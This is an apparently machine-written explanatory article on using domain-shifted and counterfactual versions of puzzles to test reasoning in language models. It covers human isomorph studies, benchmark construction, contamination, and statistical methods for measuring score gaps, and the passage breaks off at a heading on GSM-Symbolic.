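# Domain shift as a way of writing novel questions to test reasoning in language models

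## What a domain-shifted question is and why anyone asks one

In language model testing, domain shift means moving a question to a setting, vocabulary, rule set or language unlike those in which it mostly appears in the model's training data. The tester takes a seed question with a known answer and writes one or more shifted versions of it. If a model solves the seed but fails a shifted version, its skill may depend on the question's familiar form.

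A very old river-crossing puzzle can serve as a seed:

> A farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. His boat holds him and one of the three. If he leaves the wolf alone with the goat, the wolf eats the goat. If he leaves the goat alone with the cabbage, the goat eats the cabbage. In what order should he make the crossings?

And this is a shifted version of it:

> A technician has to move three open flasks, one each of osk, velm and tarn, from one cold room to another. Her trolley holds one flask. If she leaves the osk alone with the velm, the velm spoils. If she leaves the velm alone with the tarn, the tarn spoils. In what order should she make the trips?

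The farmer takes the goat over, comes back alone, takes the wolf over, brings the goat back, takes the cabbage over, comes back alone and takes the goat over again. He can also swap the wolf and the cabbage in this sequence. The same seven trips solve the technician's problem, with velm replacing goat, osk replacing wolf and tarn replacing cabbage.

A problem's structure is the set of relations and steps that determine its solution, whatever the problem is about. Here, the structure is three items, one of which is incompatible with both of the others, and room for one item on each trip. The surface content is the story, names, subject matter and wording. Two problems are isomorphic if they have the same structure but different surface content. More precisely, a one-to-one mapping f pairs every situation in one problem with a situation in the other, and a legal move leads from situation s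 to t exactly when a legal move leads from f(s) to f(t). Since a solution is a chain of moves, each step of a solution to one problem can be translated into a step of a solution to the other.

Some shifted versions are deliberately not isomorphic to their seeds. A counterfactual version keeps a familiar task but states a different rule from the usual one. One of Wu and colleagues' tasks, for example, is addition in base 9.

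### Where a right answer can come from

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a vast body of text that includes web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code, adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. They then train it on examples of good answers and often on problems whose answers a program can check. Reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, get a lot of training on these checkable problems.

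Published tests and discussions of them are on the web, which also supplies much of the text used to train language models. The presence of test questions or near copies in the training data is called contamination, and it makes a high score on a published test hard to interpret. The model may recall the answers. It may instead have learned a procedure that works on problems with a certain look, and use it on any problem that looks similar. Or it may have a general procedure that starts from the relations stated in the question and works equally well whether the question is about flasks or goats.

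People also tie procedures to familiar forms of a problem. Hinsley, Hayes and Simon (1977) read algebra word problems aloud, slowly, and more than half of their listeners settled on a problem type before hearing a fifth of the text. After hearing only "A river steamer", one listener expected a comparison of upstream and downstream times. This is efficient for an expert, but it leads to mistakes when a familiar cue appears in a problem with a different structure. In the 1980s, Ross taught people methods for solving probability problems and found that they often chose the method whose worked example shared the new problem's story, even when that method did not fit.

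A model that can only recall exact text gets little help from a newly written puzzle in the usual style, say with a fox, a hen and a sack of grain. But a procedure tied to that style would solve the puzzle as well as a general one would. A shifted version is meant to distinguish the two procedures. A right answer still leaves some doubt, since the model may recognise the wolf and the goat behind the osk and the velm and translate the old solution. It is not obvious whether this re-identification is a failure of the test or a success of the model, and psychologists have usually treated the human equivalent as an achievement.

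### Isomorphs and analogies in human problem solving

The method is older than language models. Hayes and Simon (1977) studied disguised versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves discs of different sizes between three pegs. The solver may move only one disc at a time, must take it from the top of a stack, and may not put it on a smaller disc. The disguised versions replaced the discs and pegs with three monsters of different sizes holding globes of different sizes.

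Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991), in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*, give the rules of two such versions. In the Monster Move problem, monsters pass globes to each other. A monster with two globes may hand over only the larger, and no globe may go to a monster who already holds a larger one. The globes stand for the discs and the monsters for the pegs, with the order of size reversed. In the Monster Change problem, the globes stay where they are and change size. If two globes are the same size, only the one held by the larger monster may change, and no globe may take the size of a globe held by a larger monster. In this version, the monsters stand for the discs and the three globe sizes for the pegs.

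All of these have the same 27 situations and the same legal moves between them, so neither the number of choices nor the length of the shortest solution can explain a difference in difficulty. Yet Hayes and Simon found that Change problems took about twice as long as Move problems. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon (1985) tried a wider range of isomorphs. The hardest took roughly half an hour, up to 16 times as long as the easiest, the plain disc-and-peg puzzle, which took less than two minutes.

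Kotovsky and Kushmerick attribute the difficulty of the monster problems to working memory. To check a move in the Move problem, the solver compares globes that are in plain view, though sometimes held by different monsters. In the Change problem, the solver has to imagine a globe at its new size and remember that image while comparing it with another. People spent most of their time on slow, error-prone moves that left them as far from the goal as when they began. Once they could apply the rules easily, they finished in about a minute, at much the same speed in either version. Lewis and Spoor (1993), in *Thinking With a Mouse*, dispute the explanation. Their participants solved the Change problem in about half the time when they could click on monsters on a screen instead of working on paper. Lewis and Spoor argue that people struggle to picture objects changing size because ordinary solid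 things don't do that. Only six people worked on paper, so the comparison is weak. On either account, the participants were able to do the reasoning, but the surface content multiplied the time they needed.

A new cover story does not always have this effect. Greeno (1974) and Jeffries and colleagues (1977) replaced the characters in the missionaries-and-cannibals puzzle with other pairs of creatures, such as elves and men, and found no measurable change in solution times or in the pattern of moves. Unlike the monsters, these creatures changed only the names and not what the solver had to picture and remember. The same distinction matters when writing a shifted question for a model, because an isomorphic version may still require more work at every step.

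Practice on one isomorph can also be slow to carry over to another. In *A Study of Transfer Between Isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi Problem* (2000), training on a Move problem gave people no advantage on their first trial of a Change problem. The benefit built up gradually and showed on the third trial.

The best-known experiments on solving a problem by drawing on another subject are in *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980). They used a problem devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker, in which a doctor must use rays to destroy an inoperable stomach tumour without destroying healthy tissue. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the tissue they pass through on the way, and weaker rays would harm neither. One good answer is to send several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

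Before they saw this problem, some participants read about a general who wants to capture a fortress at the centre of a country. Many roads lead to it, but all are mined so that only small groups can pass. He divides his army, sends each group down a different road, and has the groups arrive together. The fortress corresponds to the tumour, the army to the rays, and the small groups to weak rays. The match is close, but Gick and Holyoak point out that it is not a strict isomorphism. The mines would destroy the army, whereas the rays would do the destroying, and the medical problem has nothing that corresponds to the roads.

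Of the participants who had the story in front of them and a hint that it might help, 76% proposed the converging rays, compared with 8% of those who had read no story. A third group read about a general who sends his men down the same roads to put on an impressive parade. This version described the setting and the solution in almost the same words, but the general's problem no longer resembled the doctor's, and 49% of the group proposed the converging rays. So the participants used the story's structure as well as its imagery.

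Gick and Holyoak then tested whether people would use the fortress story without a hint. They presented it as one of three passages in a memory test, then set the radiation problem as a separate task. They told 12 people that one of the stories might help, and 11 of them (92%) found the solution. Of the 15 people who were not told, 3 (20%) found it, and two of those three gave only a partial answer and said they had not thought of using the stories. Forgetting cannot explain the difference, because the two groups recalled the fortress story about equally well. When the fortress story was the only passage in the memory test, 43% solved the problem before any hint and 76% by the end. The groups were small, especially in the three-story experiment, but the effect of the hint was very large, and Bauernschmidt replicated it in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*.

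The textbook chapter *10.6 Problem-Solving by Analogy* divides solving a problem by analogy into noticing that two problems correspond, mapping the parts of one onto the other, and applying the mapping to produce a solution. Gick and Holyoak's participants mostly failed at noticing. A language model that gets a shifted question wrong could have failed at any of the three steps, or could have failed to work the problem out from scratch, and the wrong answer alone is not enough to tell which. A hint can help distinguish these failures in a model, as it did in students.

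### The older meaning in machine learning

"Domain shift" had an established technical sense before anyone applied it to puzzles for language models. It refers to a difference between the data on which developers train a system and the data on which they test or use it. A classifier that learned to recognise pedestrians from daytime photographs, and then has to work at night, has undergone a domain shift. The textbook case is covariate shift. Writing x for the input and y for the correct output, it is

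P_train(x) ≠ P_test(x), while P_train(y | x) = P_test(y | x).

The inputs become more or less common than they were, and the correct output for any given input stays as it was.

A puzzle moved from boats to trolleys fits this formula loosely, because texts about velm are rare or absent in training and the right answer still follows from the question in the same way. Even addition in base 9 fits if x includes the sentence stating the base. In practice, though, an engineer with a pedestrian classifier usually has both sets of photographs, can measure how they differ, and wants to repair the system. The tester of a language model creates the shift on purpose to test the model, and usually has never seen the training data.

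### Knowing what a model has not seen

A shifted question serves its purpose only if its new form is out of distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data. For most leading commercial models, outsiders cannot verify this because the companies do not release their full training data. That data may also include material that never appeared on the public web, such as licensed text, text written by other models, and practice problems produced by contractors or programs. Some of those practice problems may well be disguised puzzles, particularly once a published test has drawn attention to a weakness.

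Access to the training data would only partly settle whether a question is unlike anything in it. A search easily finds exact copies and, with more effort, close paraphrases, but it can miss an isomorph with different names, which may share no phrase with the question. Distance from the training data is also a matter of degree, and it depends on which features one compares. A new board game has unfamiliar rules, but its dice, turns and pieces may work much as they do in other games. A mixture of chess and draughts is close to both. *Baba Is You*, a video game in which the player rewrites the rules by pushing words around, is much further from either, though experience of other games still helps.

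Testers therefore rely on indirect evidence. They write questions after a model's training cutoff or keep them unpublished. They also use programs to generate random questions with invented words, so an earlier exact copy is very unlikely. They can estimate how rare a language is, for instance by counting the public code repositories in a programming language. A few developers publish their model's training text, which testers can search, but the result applies only to that model.

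Nearly all of this evidence concerns surface content. A puzzle generated yesterday from nonsense words can have a structure that appears in thousands of textbooks. For many shifted questions this is acceptable and even intended, because the tester wants to put a structure the model can handle into a form it has not seen. It is a problem only when someone takes success on such a question as proof that the model has solved an entirely new kind of problem.

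### Kinds of shift

Test writers use five main kinds of shift, and often combine them: the puzzle about the flasks changes both the story and the names.

| What shifts | Example | What it keeps | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject or story | The farmer's crossing becomes a technician's trips between cold rooms | The structure, and the answer once translated | The setting, and the everyday knowledge that goes with it |
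| Names (obfuscation) | "Wolf", "goat" and "cabbage" become arbitrary strings of letters | The structure and the rest of the text | The meaning of the names, with any hints they carry |
| A rule or condition (counterfactual version) | The wolf eats cabbage and ignores the goat, so the cabbage must cross first | The setting, the vocabulary and most of the rules | One stated rule, and usually the answer |
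| Physical laws | A force sets a body's speed instead of its acceleration: how far does a cart roll after the push ends? | Ordinary objects, and the mathematics of working from a stated law | The law, and so the answer that experience or a textbook would supply |
| Language | The puzzle in a language with little written text, or a coding task in a little-used programming language | The task and what counts as solving it | The words and grammar in which the model has to read or write |

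## How to write a shifted question and check that it is sound

A model can fail a shifted question because the question is ambiguous, harder than its seed or simply wrong. Most of the work in writing one goes into ruling these out. A textbook problem about two pipes can illustrate the steps:

> One pipe fills an empty tank in 3 hours. Another fills it in 6 hours. How long do they take together?

### The seed and its structure

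The tester first checks that the model solves the seed reliably, by asking it several times and with different numbers. If the model solves the pipe problem only two times in three, a failure on the shifted version may have nothing to do with the shift. The tester also solves the seed by hand, because published answers are sometimes wrong. MATH, a widely used set of competition problems, gives 1 as the only solution of √(3x + 6) = x + 2, although −2 also works. Srivastava, Annarose M B and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, found models that reproduced flawed answers like this one. The models stopped doing so when the researchers corrected and varied the problems, which suggests that the models had memorised the published answers.

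Next, the tester writes out the structure. A pipe that fills the tank in a hours supplies 1/a of a tank per hour, so two pipes together take a time T given by

1/T = 1/a + 1/b.

If the pipes take 3 and 6 hours to fill the tank separately, together they fill 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2 of it per hour, so the tank is full after 2 hours. The structure also includes assumptions the question doesn't state: both pipes open at the same moment, each flows at a steady rate, neither slows the other, and nothing leaks. Readers assume all this because they know about pipes and school problems. A writer can easily lose one of these assumptions when replacing the pipes with something else.

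### Changing the subject, the words or the rule

The tester then decides what to change, preferably one thing at a time, and pairs each element of the seed with an element of the new question. *From Abstract to Contextual* (2026), which turns abstract mathematics problems into stories, has a model write out this mapping before it starts on the story. To move the pipes problem into biochemistry, the tester might pair the tank with a batch of some substance and the pipes with two enzymes that break it down:

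> One enzyme breaks down a batch of a substance in 3 hours. Another breaks down the same batch in 6 hours. How long do they take together?

Real enzymes need not behave like pipes, so the mapping can fail even though it looks complete. An enzyme works at full speed only while there is enough of the substance to saturate it, and it slows down as the substance runs out. Suppose the faster enzyme breaks down half the batch in the first half-hour and takes another two and a half hours over the rest, while the slower one works at a steady rate. Together they would finish in about 1.8 hours, because the slower enzyme does more of its work while the faster one is slow. The rates measured in two separate runs therefore do not add up to the rate of the joint run.

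A model that knows this might reply that the question lacks information, and the tester would mark it wrong for applying its knowledge of biochemistry. The tester can add that both enzymes work at constant rates and do not affect each other, but then the seed needs a matching sentence about its pipes, or the shifted version will be more explicit. It may be simpler to pick another subject, such as two printers sharing a print run.

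Nonsense words cause the opposite trouble, because they bring too little knowledge with them:

> A tesk morbs a pralt in 3 hours. A hurn morbs the same pralt in 6 hours. How long do they take together?

This question has no definite answer because it depends on what morbing is like. If morbing a pralt is like filling a tank, the answer is 2 hours, but if it is like two people walking a road together, the answer is 6 hours. The word "fills" implies that two pipes can share the work, and "morbs" doesn't. The tester has to restore the missing information by stating that each morbs at a steady rate and that they can work on different parts of the pralt at once without getting in each other's way.

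A counterfactual version keeps the pipes and changes a rule:

> One pipe fills an empty tank in 3 hours. Another fills it in 6 hours. Whenever both are open, the slower pipe delivers water at half its usual rate. How long do they take together?

The slower pipe now supplies 1/12 of a tank per hour instead of 1/6. Since 1/3 + 1/12 = 5/12, the tank fills in 12/5 = 2.4 hours. The second pipe could also be turned into a drain that empties a full tank in 6 hours. The tank then gains 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6 per hour and is full after 6 hours. In both cases, a model that answers 2 hours has probably solved the seed question instead. The drain question is less novel, though, because many textbooks have problems with one pipe and one drain. It also needs the words "at a steady rate", since a real drain slows down as the water level falls.

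### Solving and checking the new question

Someone who has not seen the mapping should now solve the new question from its text alone, because the writer knows the intended meaning and will tend to read it into the question. If the writer had worded the changed rule as "the slower pipe counts half", one solver might halve the pipe's rate and get 2.4 hours, while another might halve its filling time and get 1.5 hours. The writer should reword the question until independent solvers agree on the answer.

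A program can check some of this more thoroughly. For a puzzle like the river crossing, it can list every situation and legal move in both versions and test whether the mapping pairs them all. For a problem with a formula, it can compute both answers for many different inputs. Agreement on one set of numbers proves little. In the pipe problem, for example, a model that just divides the larger number by the smaller, 6 by 3, gets the seed's correct answer of 2. The drain version has a similar defect, because its answer, 6, is already in the question. Filling times of 10 and 15 hours remove both defects. The answers are then 6 hours for the seed, 7.5 for the half-rate version, and 30 for the drain version.

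Names can also give clues. In *RE-IMAGINE*, Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant variables to short programs and asked models to find a property of the program's loop. Models did worse when the irrelevant variables had names like those of the real ones than when their names began with "junk". A question about tesks and hurns may also contain clues. The wording "How long do they take together?" is typical of the pipes problem and may be enough for a model to recognize it. A tester who wants to know whether the model can find the structure unaided should reword that sentence, but one who only wants to remove the meaning of the nouns can leave it.

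Equal difficulty is harder to establish. Counting the steps in each solution is a start. The half-rate version has one more step than its seed, and its fractions are more awkward. An ordinary problem with pipes of 3 and 12 hours makes a good control, because it leads to the same sum, 1/3 + 1/12, and the same answer, 2.4 hours. If the model solves the control but fails the half-rate version, the fractions are not the cause, though the extra step might be. Problems with the same number of steps can still differ in difficulty. People found some of the disguised Tower of Hanoi puzzles far harder than the original, even though the puzzles matched it move for move.

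The last addition is a comprehension check, a simple question to test whether the model understood the changed rule. For the pipes, it could be "When both pipes are open, what fraction of the tank does the slower pipe fill in an hour?" A model that answers 1/12 here and 2 hours to the main question has understood the rule but failed to apply it. If it gets both wrong, it may have misunderstood the wording, and the tester can conclude little about its ability to reason under the new rule. The check belongs in a separate conversation because its answer is the first step of the main solution.

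### Programs that generate new versions

Once the structure is written out, a tester can turn it into a program that produces as many versions of the question as needed. Srivastava and colleagues call a test made this way a functional benchmark. They replace each question and answer with three functions. "Inputs" draws random values within suitable limits, "problem" puts the values into the text of the question, and "solution" computes the answer from them.

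One MATH problem is to find the probability that the two E's are not next to each other when the letters of SIXTEEN are randomly rearranged. The answer is 5/7. For any string of n letters with exactly two E's, the answer is (n − 2)/n, so a program can create new versions by generating a string of 6 to 16 letters with two E's and computing the fraction. GPT-4 solved the original but only one of three generated versions. The shift is mild because the subject and nearly all the wording stay the same. It catches a memorised answer, but a model using a procedure that depends on the usual form of such problems could still succeed.

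Srivastava and colleagues rewrote 2,060 of the 5,000 problems in MATH's test set by hand, chosen to include every problem that a group of leading models of the time had solved. They generated three versions of each and counted a problem as solved only if the model got the original and all three versions right. GPT-4's score fell from 25.98% to 10.82%, or about 15 percentage points. The published figures look larger because they give the drop as a share of the original score. By that measure, GPT-4 lost 58.35%, the least of any model, and the worst model lost 80.31%. Of the 541 problems GPT-4 still solved, 239 had the same text in every version because the team had been unable to vary them.

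A model gets credit for a problem only if it solves all four versions, the original and three generated ones. A model that solves each version 80% of the time would solve all four only 41% of the time, so its score would appear to fall by about half. But the measured gap was close to its final size after one generated version and grew only slightly with the next two, so bad luck across several versions cannot be the main cause of the gap.

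Unequal difficulty is a more serious worry. Another problem asks for the probability that spinning two spinners with single-digit labels gives an even two-digit product. The program that varies it can produce five-digit labels and add several sections to the first spinner. GPT-4 solved the original but gave up on every generated version, which Srivastava and colleagues take as a sign that its first answer was spurious. But only the method stayed the same, and the arithmetic became far heavier. They also used simple prompts that did not ask for step-by-step working, and they expected better prompting to narrow the gap. These results are for 2023 models and probably overstate how much even those models depended on memory.

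### Mutating the solution

RE-IMAGINE, a system from Microsoft Research, automates most of what Srivastava and colleagues did by hand. It translates a question into code, changes the code, describes the change in words and runs the new code to get the answer. Xu and colleagues applied it to GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, using model-written Python solutions published by an earlier project. They kept only problems where the code produced the right answer and used exactly the numbers in the question. The system then changed the code, and GPT-4o wrote the sentence describing the change.

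The mutations fall into levels, modelled on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. Level 1 is the original question. Level 2 changes the question without changing the reasoning it calls for. Level 3 leaves the original text in place and adds a sentence that revises part of it. Applied to the pipes, the main mutations might look like this:

| Level | Mutation | Version of the pipes problem | Answer |
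|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | The pipes take 3 and 6 hours | 2 hours |
| 2 | New values | The pipes take 10 and 15 hours | 6 hours |
| 2 | Useless information | "Painting the tank takes 2 hours longer than filling it from the first pipe" | 2 hours |
| 3 | Overwritten value | "Suppose the second pipe takes 3 hours instead of 6" | 1.5 hours |
| 3 | Added dependence | "Suppose a third pipe, which fills the tank in 2 hours, runs in addition to the other two" | 1 hour |
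| 3 | Inserted condition | "Suppose the second pipe delivers nothing if the first takes less than 4 hours" | 3 hours |

To catch bad wording, the system asks GPT-4o to turn the finished question back into code, and the new code must give the expected answer. Xu and colleagues also reviewed 50 examples of each mutation by hand. They found no faulty questions among those with useless information, 3.33% among those with new values, 5% for each of added dependences and inserted conditions, and 6.67% for overwritten values. (These percentages fit samples of 60 better than samples of 50.)

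They tested models from the Phi, Llama and GPT families, including Phi-4, Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's o1-preview, all three from late 2024. Most scored around 95% on the original problems. Changing only the values lowered accuracy by about 10% for nearly all of them, more than the faulty questions could explain, and Level 3 mutations lowered it more. Accuracy also fell on a test in which models predict the output of short Python functions. Those questions are code from the start, so GPT-4o could not introduce errors by translating them.

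Lawrence writes in *A Ladder of Reasoning* that the mutated problems are designed to be no harder for a solver with the right strategy. By the team's own count, however, every mutation of the arithmetic problems except substituting new values adds a step. Xu and colleagues compared questions with equal numbers of steps, and models still did worse on the mutated ones. They even did worse on Level 3 questions with three steps than on original questions with seven. This is good evidence that length alone does not explain the drop. But the count covers only arithmetic operations, and in a Level 3 question the solver must also work out which earlier statement the last sentence overrides.

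Another of their experiments suggests that the unfamiliar format caused some of the difficulty. The standard prompt contained eight worked examples, all original problems. When Xu and colleagues instead showed the models original problems alongside mutated versions of the same problems, most models did significantly better on the mutated test questions, so the first result had apparently understated their ability.

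### Rewriting the story automatically

Unlike these two systems, *ThinkBench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tries to move problems into a new subject. It starts with 530 problems from the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, and 198 multiple-choice science questions from GPQA Diamond. One agent, a language model with a fixed role, proposes a new scenario. Another rewrites the problem to fit it, usually a sentence at a time. Other agents check that the scenario suits the problem, that each new sentence keeps the original meaning and agrees with the ones before it, and that the finished question is consistent with the original. If a check fails, the system repeats the step.

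The rewriting can be very shallow. One AIME problem gives two equations, log_x(y^x) = log_y(x^(4y)) = 10, and asks for the product xy. The new version makes x and y the growth rates of two plant species but keeps both equations in full, so a solver can ignore the plants. A rewritten chemistry question keeps all its chemicals and adds some explanation, including a remark that one reagent is known for "sulfur-based modifications". The remark is misleading because the reagent is a standard way of adding fluorine, which is what the question is about, but the checking agents let it through.

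Three mathematics undergraduates checked the new versions of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 and found that the original answers were still correct for all of them. They were told to read each new question alongside the original question and its answer, so they were comparing texts and may not have solved the new questions independently. Nobody checked the new versions of the 500 older AIME problems in this way.

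Huang and colleagues also made three noisy versions of each seed, with typing errors or irrelevant strings of text. Their main score averages accuracy on the new scenario with accuracy on whichever kind of noise lowered it most. By that score, the 16 models lost an average of 24.9% of their accuracy on AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and 11.8% on those from 2024. Huang and colleagues conclude that the older problems had leaked into training data.

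The results for the new scenarios alone are more relevant to domain shift, and they are less tidy:

| Model | Older AIME: original | Older AIME: new scenario | AIME 2024: original | AIME 2024: new scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.8% | 20.4% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.4% | 24.4% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| o1-preview | 74.2% | 63.8% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.0% | 81.6% | 80.0% | 73.3% |
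| o3-mini | 92.2% | 84.8% | 76.7% | 66.7% |

The reasoning models (o1-preview, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) lost a smaller share of their score on the older problems than GPT-4o and Llama did, but DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, both from early 2025, still dropped 10.4 and 7.4 percentage points there. Contamination would explain a larger drop on older problems, but o3-mini's drop was larger on the new ones. Only 30 problems are from 2024, so a single answer moves a score on them by 3.3 points. The students checked only those 30, so faulty rewrites among the other 500 could account for some of the drop that Huang and colleagues attribute to contamination.

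### When one model writes, judges and answers

An automated procedure becomes less reliable when the same model does several of its jobs. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models each write tests, then gave every test to all seven. Some tests were harder than others, so they divided each model's accuracy by the group's average on the same test. This ratio was higher on tests the model had written than on a test written by people, by an average of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

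Wrong answers in the key accounted for most of this advantage, 67% of it in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. The rest came from the models' choice of questions and their writing style. A model tends to repeat the mistakes it made when writing the key. If it misreads the half-rate rule, enters 1.5 hours as the correct answer and later answers 1.5, it gains a point, while a model that correctly works out 2.4 hours loses one.

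Using a model as judge adds another bias. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 wrote texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated the texts into English, and the model that had written each text scored the translations. On average, each model ranked itself first. Claude Opus 4 placed itself 0.55 of a rank higher than the other two placed it, but this advantage shrank to 0.09 when an independent program did the scoring. GPT-4.1's advantage only fell from 0.29 to 0.24, so most of it came from the texts it had written, not from its scoring. Questions with numerical answers don't need a model as judge, but the model that wrote them may still have an advantage in answering them.

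RE-IMAGINE avoids the worst of these problems because its answers come from running code. But GPT-4o wrote the new sentences, translated them back into code as a check, and was also one of the models tested. If GPT-4o writes an ambiguous sentence and then translates it back with the intended meaning, the sentence passes the check. GPT-4o is then more likely to answer that question correctly than a model that interprets the sentence differently, which would make GPT-4o's score gap look smaller and other models' gaps look larger.

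The simplest precaution is to give the jobs to different models and not test the model that wrote the questions. *IsoSci* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) excluded all of Anthropic's models from testing because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the questions, though it was also one of the three judges. Yuan and colleagues had several models pool topic ideas, rephrase one another's questions and compare answers before fixing the answer key. They then combined the resulting tests, giving less weight to those that seemed more biased. This raised the correlation between scores on the generated tests and on tests written by people from 0.655 to 0.833.

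Models that learned from much the same text can make the same mistake, so people should also solve a random sample of the questions without seeing the answer key. The sample has to be large enough to rule out faulty questions as the explanation for a score gap. If people find no faults in 50 questions, as many as 6% of the full set could still be faulty, which could account for all of a five-point gap.

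## How the gap in scores is measured and what can distort it

When the questions are ready, the tester gives the model both sets and compares the results. The score gap is accuracy on the seeds minus accuracy on their shifted versions, in percentage points:

G = A_seed − A_shifted

The relative drop expresses the same difference as a share of the seed score:

R = (A_seed − A_shifted) / A_seed

Suppose a model solves 27 of 30 seeds and 24 of their 30 shifted versions. Its accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, so the score gap is 10 points and the relative drop is 11%. The two measures are close here only because the seed score is high. A fall from 20% to 10% is also a 10-point gap, but a relative drop of 50%.

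### Comparing question by question

The two totals hide which questions changed. Because every shifted version has its own seed, the tester can sort the 30 pairs into four groups:

| | Shifted version right | Shifted version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Seed right | 23 | 4 |
| Seed wrong | 1 | 2 |

Across 30 pairs, the model lost four questions and gained one. The score gap is (b − c)/n, where b is the number lost, c is the number gained and n is the number of pairs, so the gap here is 3/30. The 25 pairs whose results did not change do not affect b − c.

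If the shift made no difference, each of the five changed pairs would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. McNemar's exact test calculates how often chance would then produce a split at least as uneven as four losses to one gain. The probability of four or more losses in five pairs is 6/32, or 0.1875. Doubling it, to allow for an equally uneven split in the other direction, gives p = 0.375. A 10-point gap on 30 questions may therefore be noise. With ten times as many questions and the same proportions, 40 losses and 10 gains, p would be about 0.00002.

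It would also be wrong to conclude from the small test that the shift had no effect. The standard error of a paired gap is approximately

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

which is 7.2 points here. The 95% interval runs from about −4 to 24 points, so the true gap could be zero or more than twice what the tester measured. Treating the two sets as unrelated would give a larger standard error, 9.1 points, because it ignores the fact that an easy seed usually has an easy shifted version. Miller recommends question-level comparison for this reason in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024).

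A model's answers also vary from run to run, because it usually picks each next word partly at random. *evalci* (2026), which describes a program for comparing test results, reports that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the published gap between two different models. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces this noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that combining this averaging with pairing can reveal differences several times smaller.

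However, many versions of one seed are less informative than many seeds, because a model that finds one version of the pipes problem hard will probably find the others hard too. The tester should calculate a separate gap for each seed, d_i, by subtracting the model's accuracy on that seed's versions from its accuracy on the seed. The overall gap is the average of these, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n, where n is the number of seeds, not versions. The tester can check the whole procedure by comparing a model with itself, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does. Two runs of the same model on the same seeds have no true gap, so a procedure that keeps finding one is faulty.

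### Equal drops from different starting scores

One model falls from 98% to 90% and another from 60% to 52%. Both have a score gap of 8 points, but the first model now makes five times as many errors and the second only a fifth more. Log-odds capture this difference. For a score p, they are

L(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

In log-odds, the first model falls from 3.89 to 2.20 (98% to 90%), a drop of 1.69, and the second falls from 0.41 to 0.08 (60% to 52%), a drop of 0.33. The first drop is about five times the second. A drop of 0.33 would take a model at 98% only to about 97%.

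The relative drop ranks the two models in the opposite order, at 8% and 13%. Which measure is better depends on what the shift does. Log-odds make sense if the shift makes every question somewhat harder. If it makes a fixed share of the questions unsolvable, say because they are faulty, each model loses about that share of its correct answers, and the relative drop is better. The tester rarely knows which is happening, so a report should give both original scores. Readers can then also see when a model started too low to show a large gap, since a model that solves 5% of the seeds can't lose more than 5 points.

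### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a problem takes k steps, the model gets each step right with probability q, and any wrong step makes the answer wrong. If the errors are independent, the model solves the problem with probability q^k. At 99% accuracy per step, it solves 82% of 20-step problems, and at 97% it solves 54%. Unfamiliar names might easily lower a model's accuracy by 2 points per step, because it occasionally copies one wrongly. That would produce a gap of about 27 points even if the model used the same kind of process.

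Varying the length of the problems helps to show whether a higher error rate per step explains the gap. At 5 steps, the same error rates of 1% and 3% per step give scores of 95% and 86%, a gap of only 9 points. If a constant difference in error rate fully explains the gap, each extra step multiplies the ratio of the shifted score to the original score by the same factor, here 0.97/0.99. A model that has chosen the wrong method for the shifted version should fail on short problems too. The formula is only a rough guide for reasoning models, which often check their work and correct mistakes.

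### Other distortions and their controls

A shifted version is often longer than its seed because it has to explain an unfamiliar setting or rule, so some of the gap in scores may come from the added length. The tester can check this by adding a passage to the seed that makes it equally long without changing the answer, then seeing how much of the gap remains. The tester can also match the two versions on the number of steps and the size of the numbers.

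If many of the wrong answers to a question agree on one value, the question may be ambiguous, and the tester should check whether that value follows from another sensible reading. If it does, both the question and its seed should be removed from the test. Someone who does not know the models' scores should make that decision, because a person who knows them may be tempted to remove only the questions that spoil a result.

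Models read text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. A familiar word is often one token, while an invented name may be split into several, which gives the model more chances to copy it wrongly. Different models may also split numbers differently. To check whether the names themselves cause errors, the tester can ask the model to repeat them or look up one fact about each. The tester can also use ordinary words in arbitrary roles instead of invented names, such as "lamp" for "goat", and see whether the gap shrinks.

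Testers usually limit how much a model may write. If the shifted version of a question takes more working, more answers will hit the limit before the model finishes, and the grader will mark them wrong. This problem arises in IsoSci, where some answers were truncated, and in EsoLang-Bench, a test in obscure programming languages that caps the number of tokens. Testers can fix this by counting truncated answers separately, then rerunning those questions with a higher limit.

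Strict grading can affect one set more than the other. The answer to the original pipes problem is 2 hours, which there are few ways to write. The answer to the half-rate version is 2.4 hours, which a model might give as 12/5 or as 2 hours 24 minutes. A program that accepts only "2.4" would reject both, and one that takes the last number in the response would read the second as 24. The grader should accept equivalent forms, and a person should read a sample of the rejected answers.

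A gap is hard to interpret without a human baseline. People took up to 16 times as long on some disguised versions of the Tower of Hanoi, so a gap alone does not show that a model cannot reason. To find out whether a model's gap is unusual, the tester can give the seed questions to one group of people and the shifted versions to another, so that nobody benefits from practice on the other version. Both groups need the same time and tools, including scratch paper if the model may write out its working.

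### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

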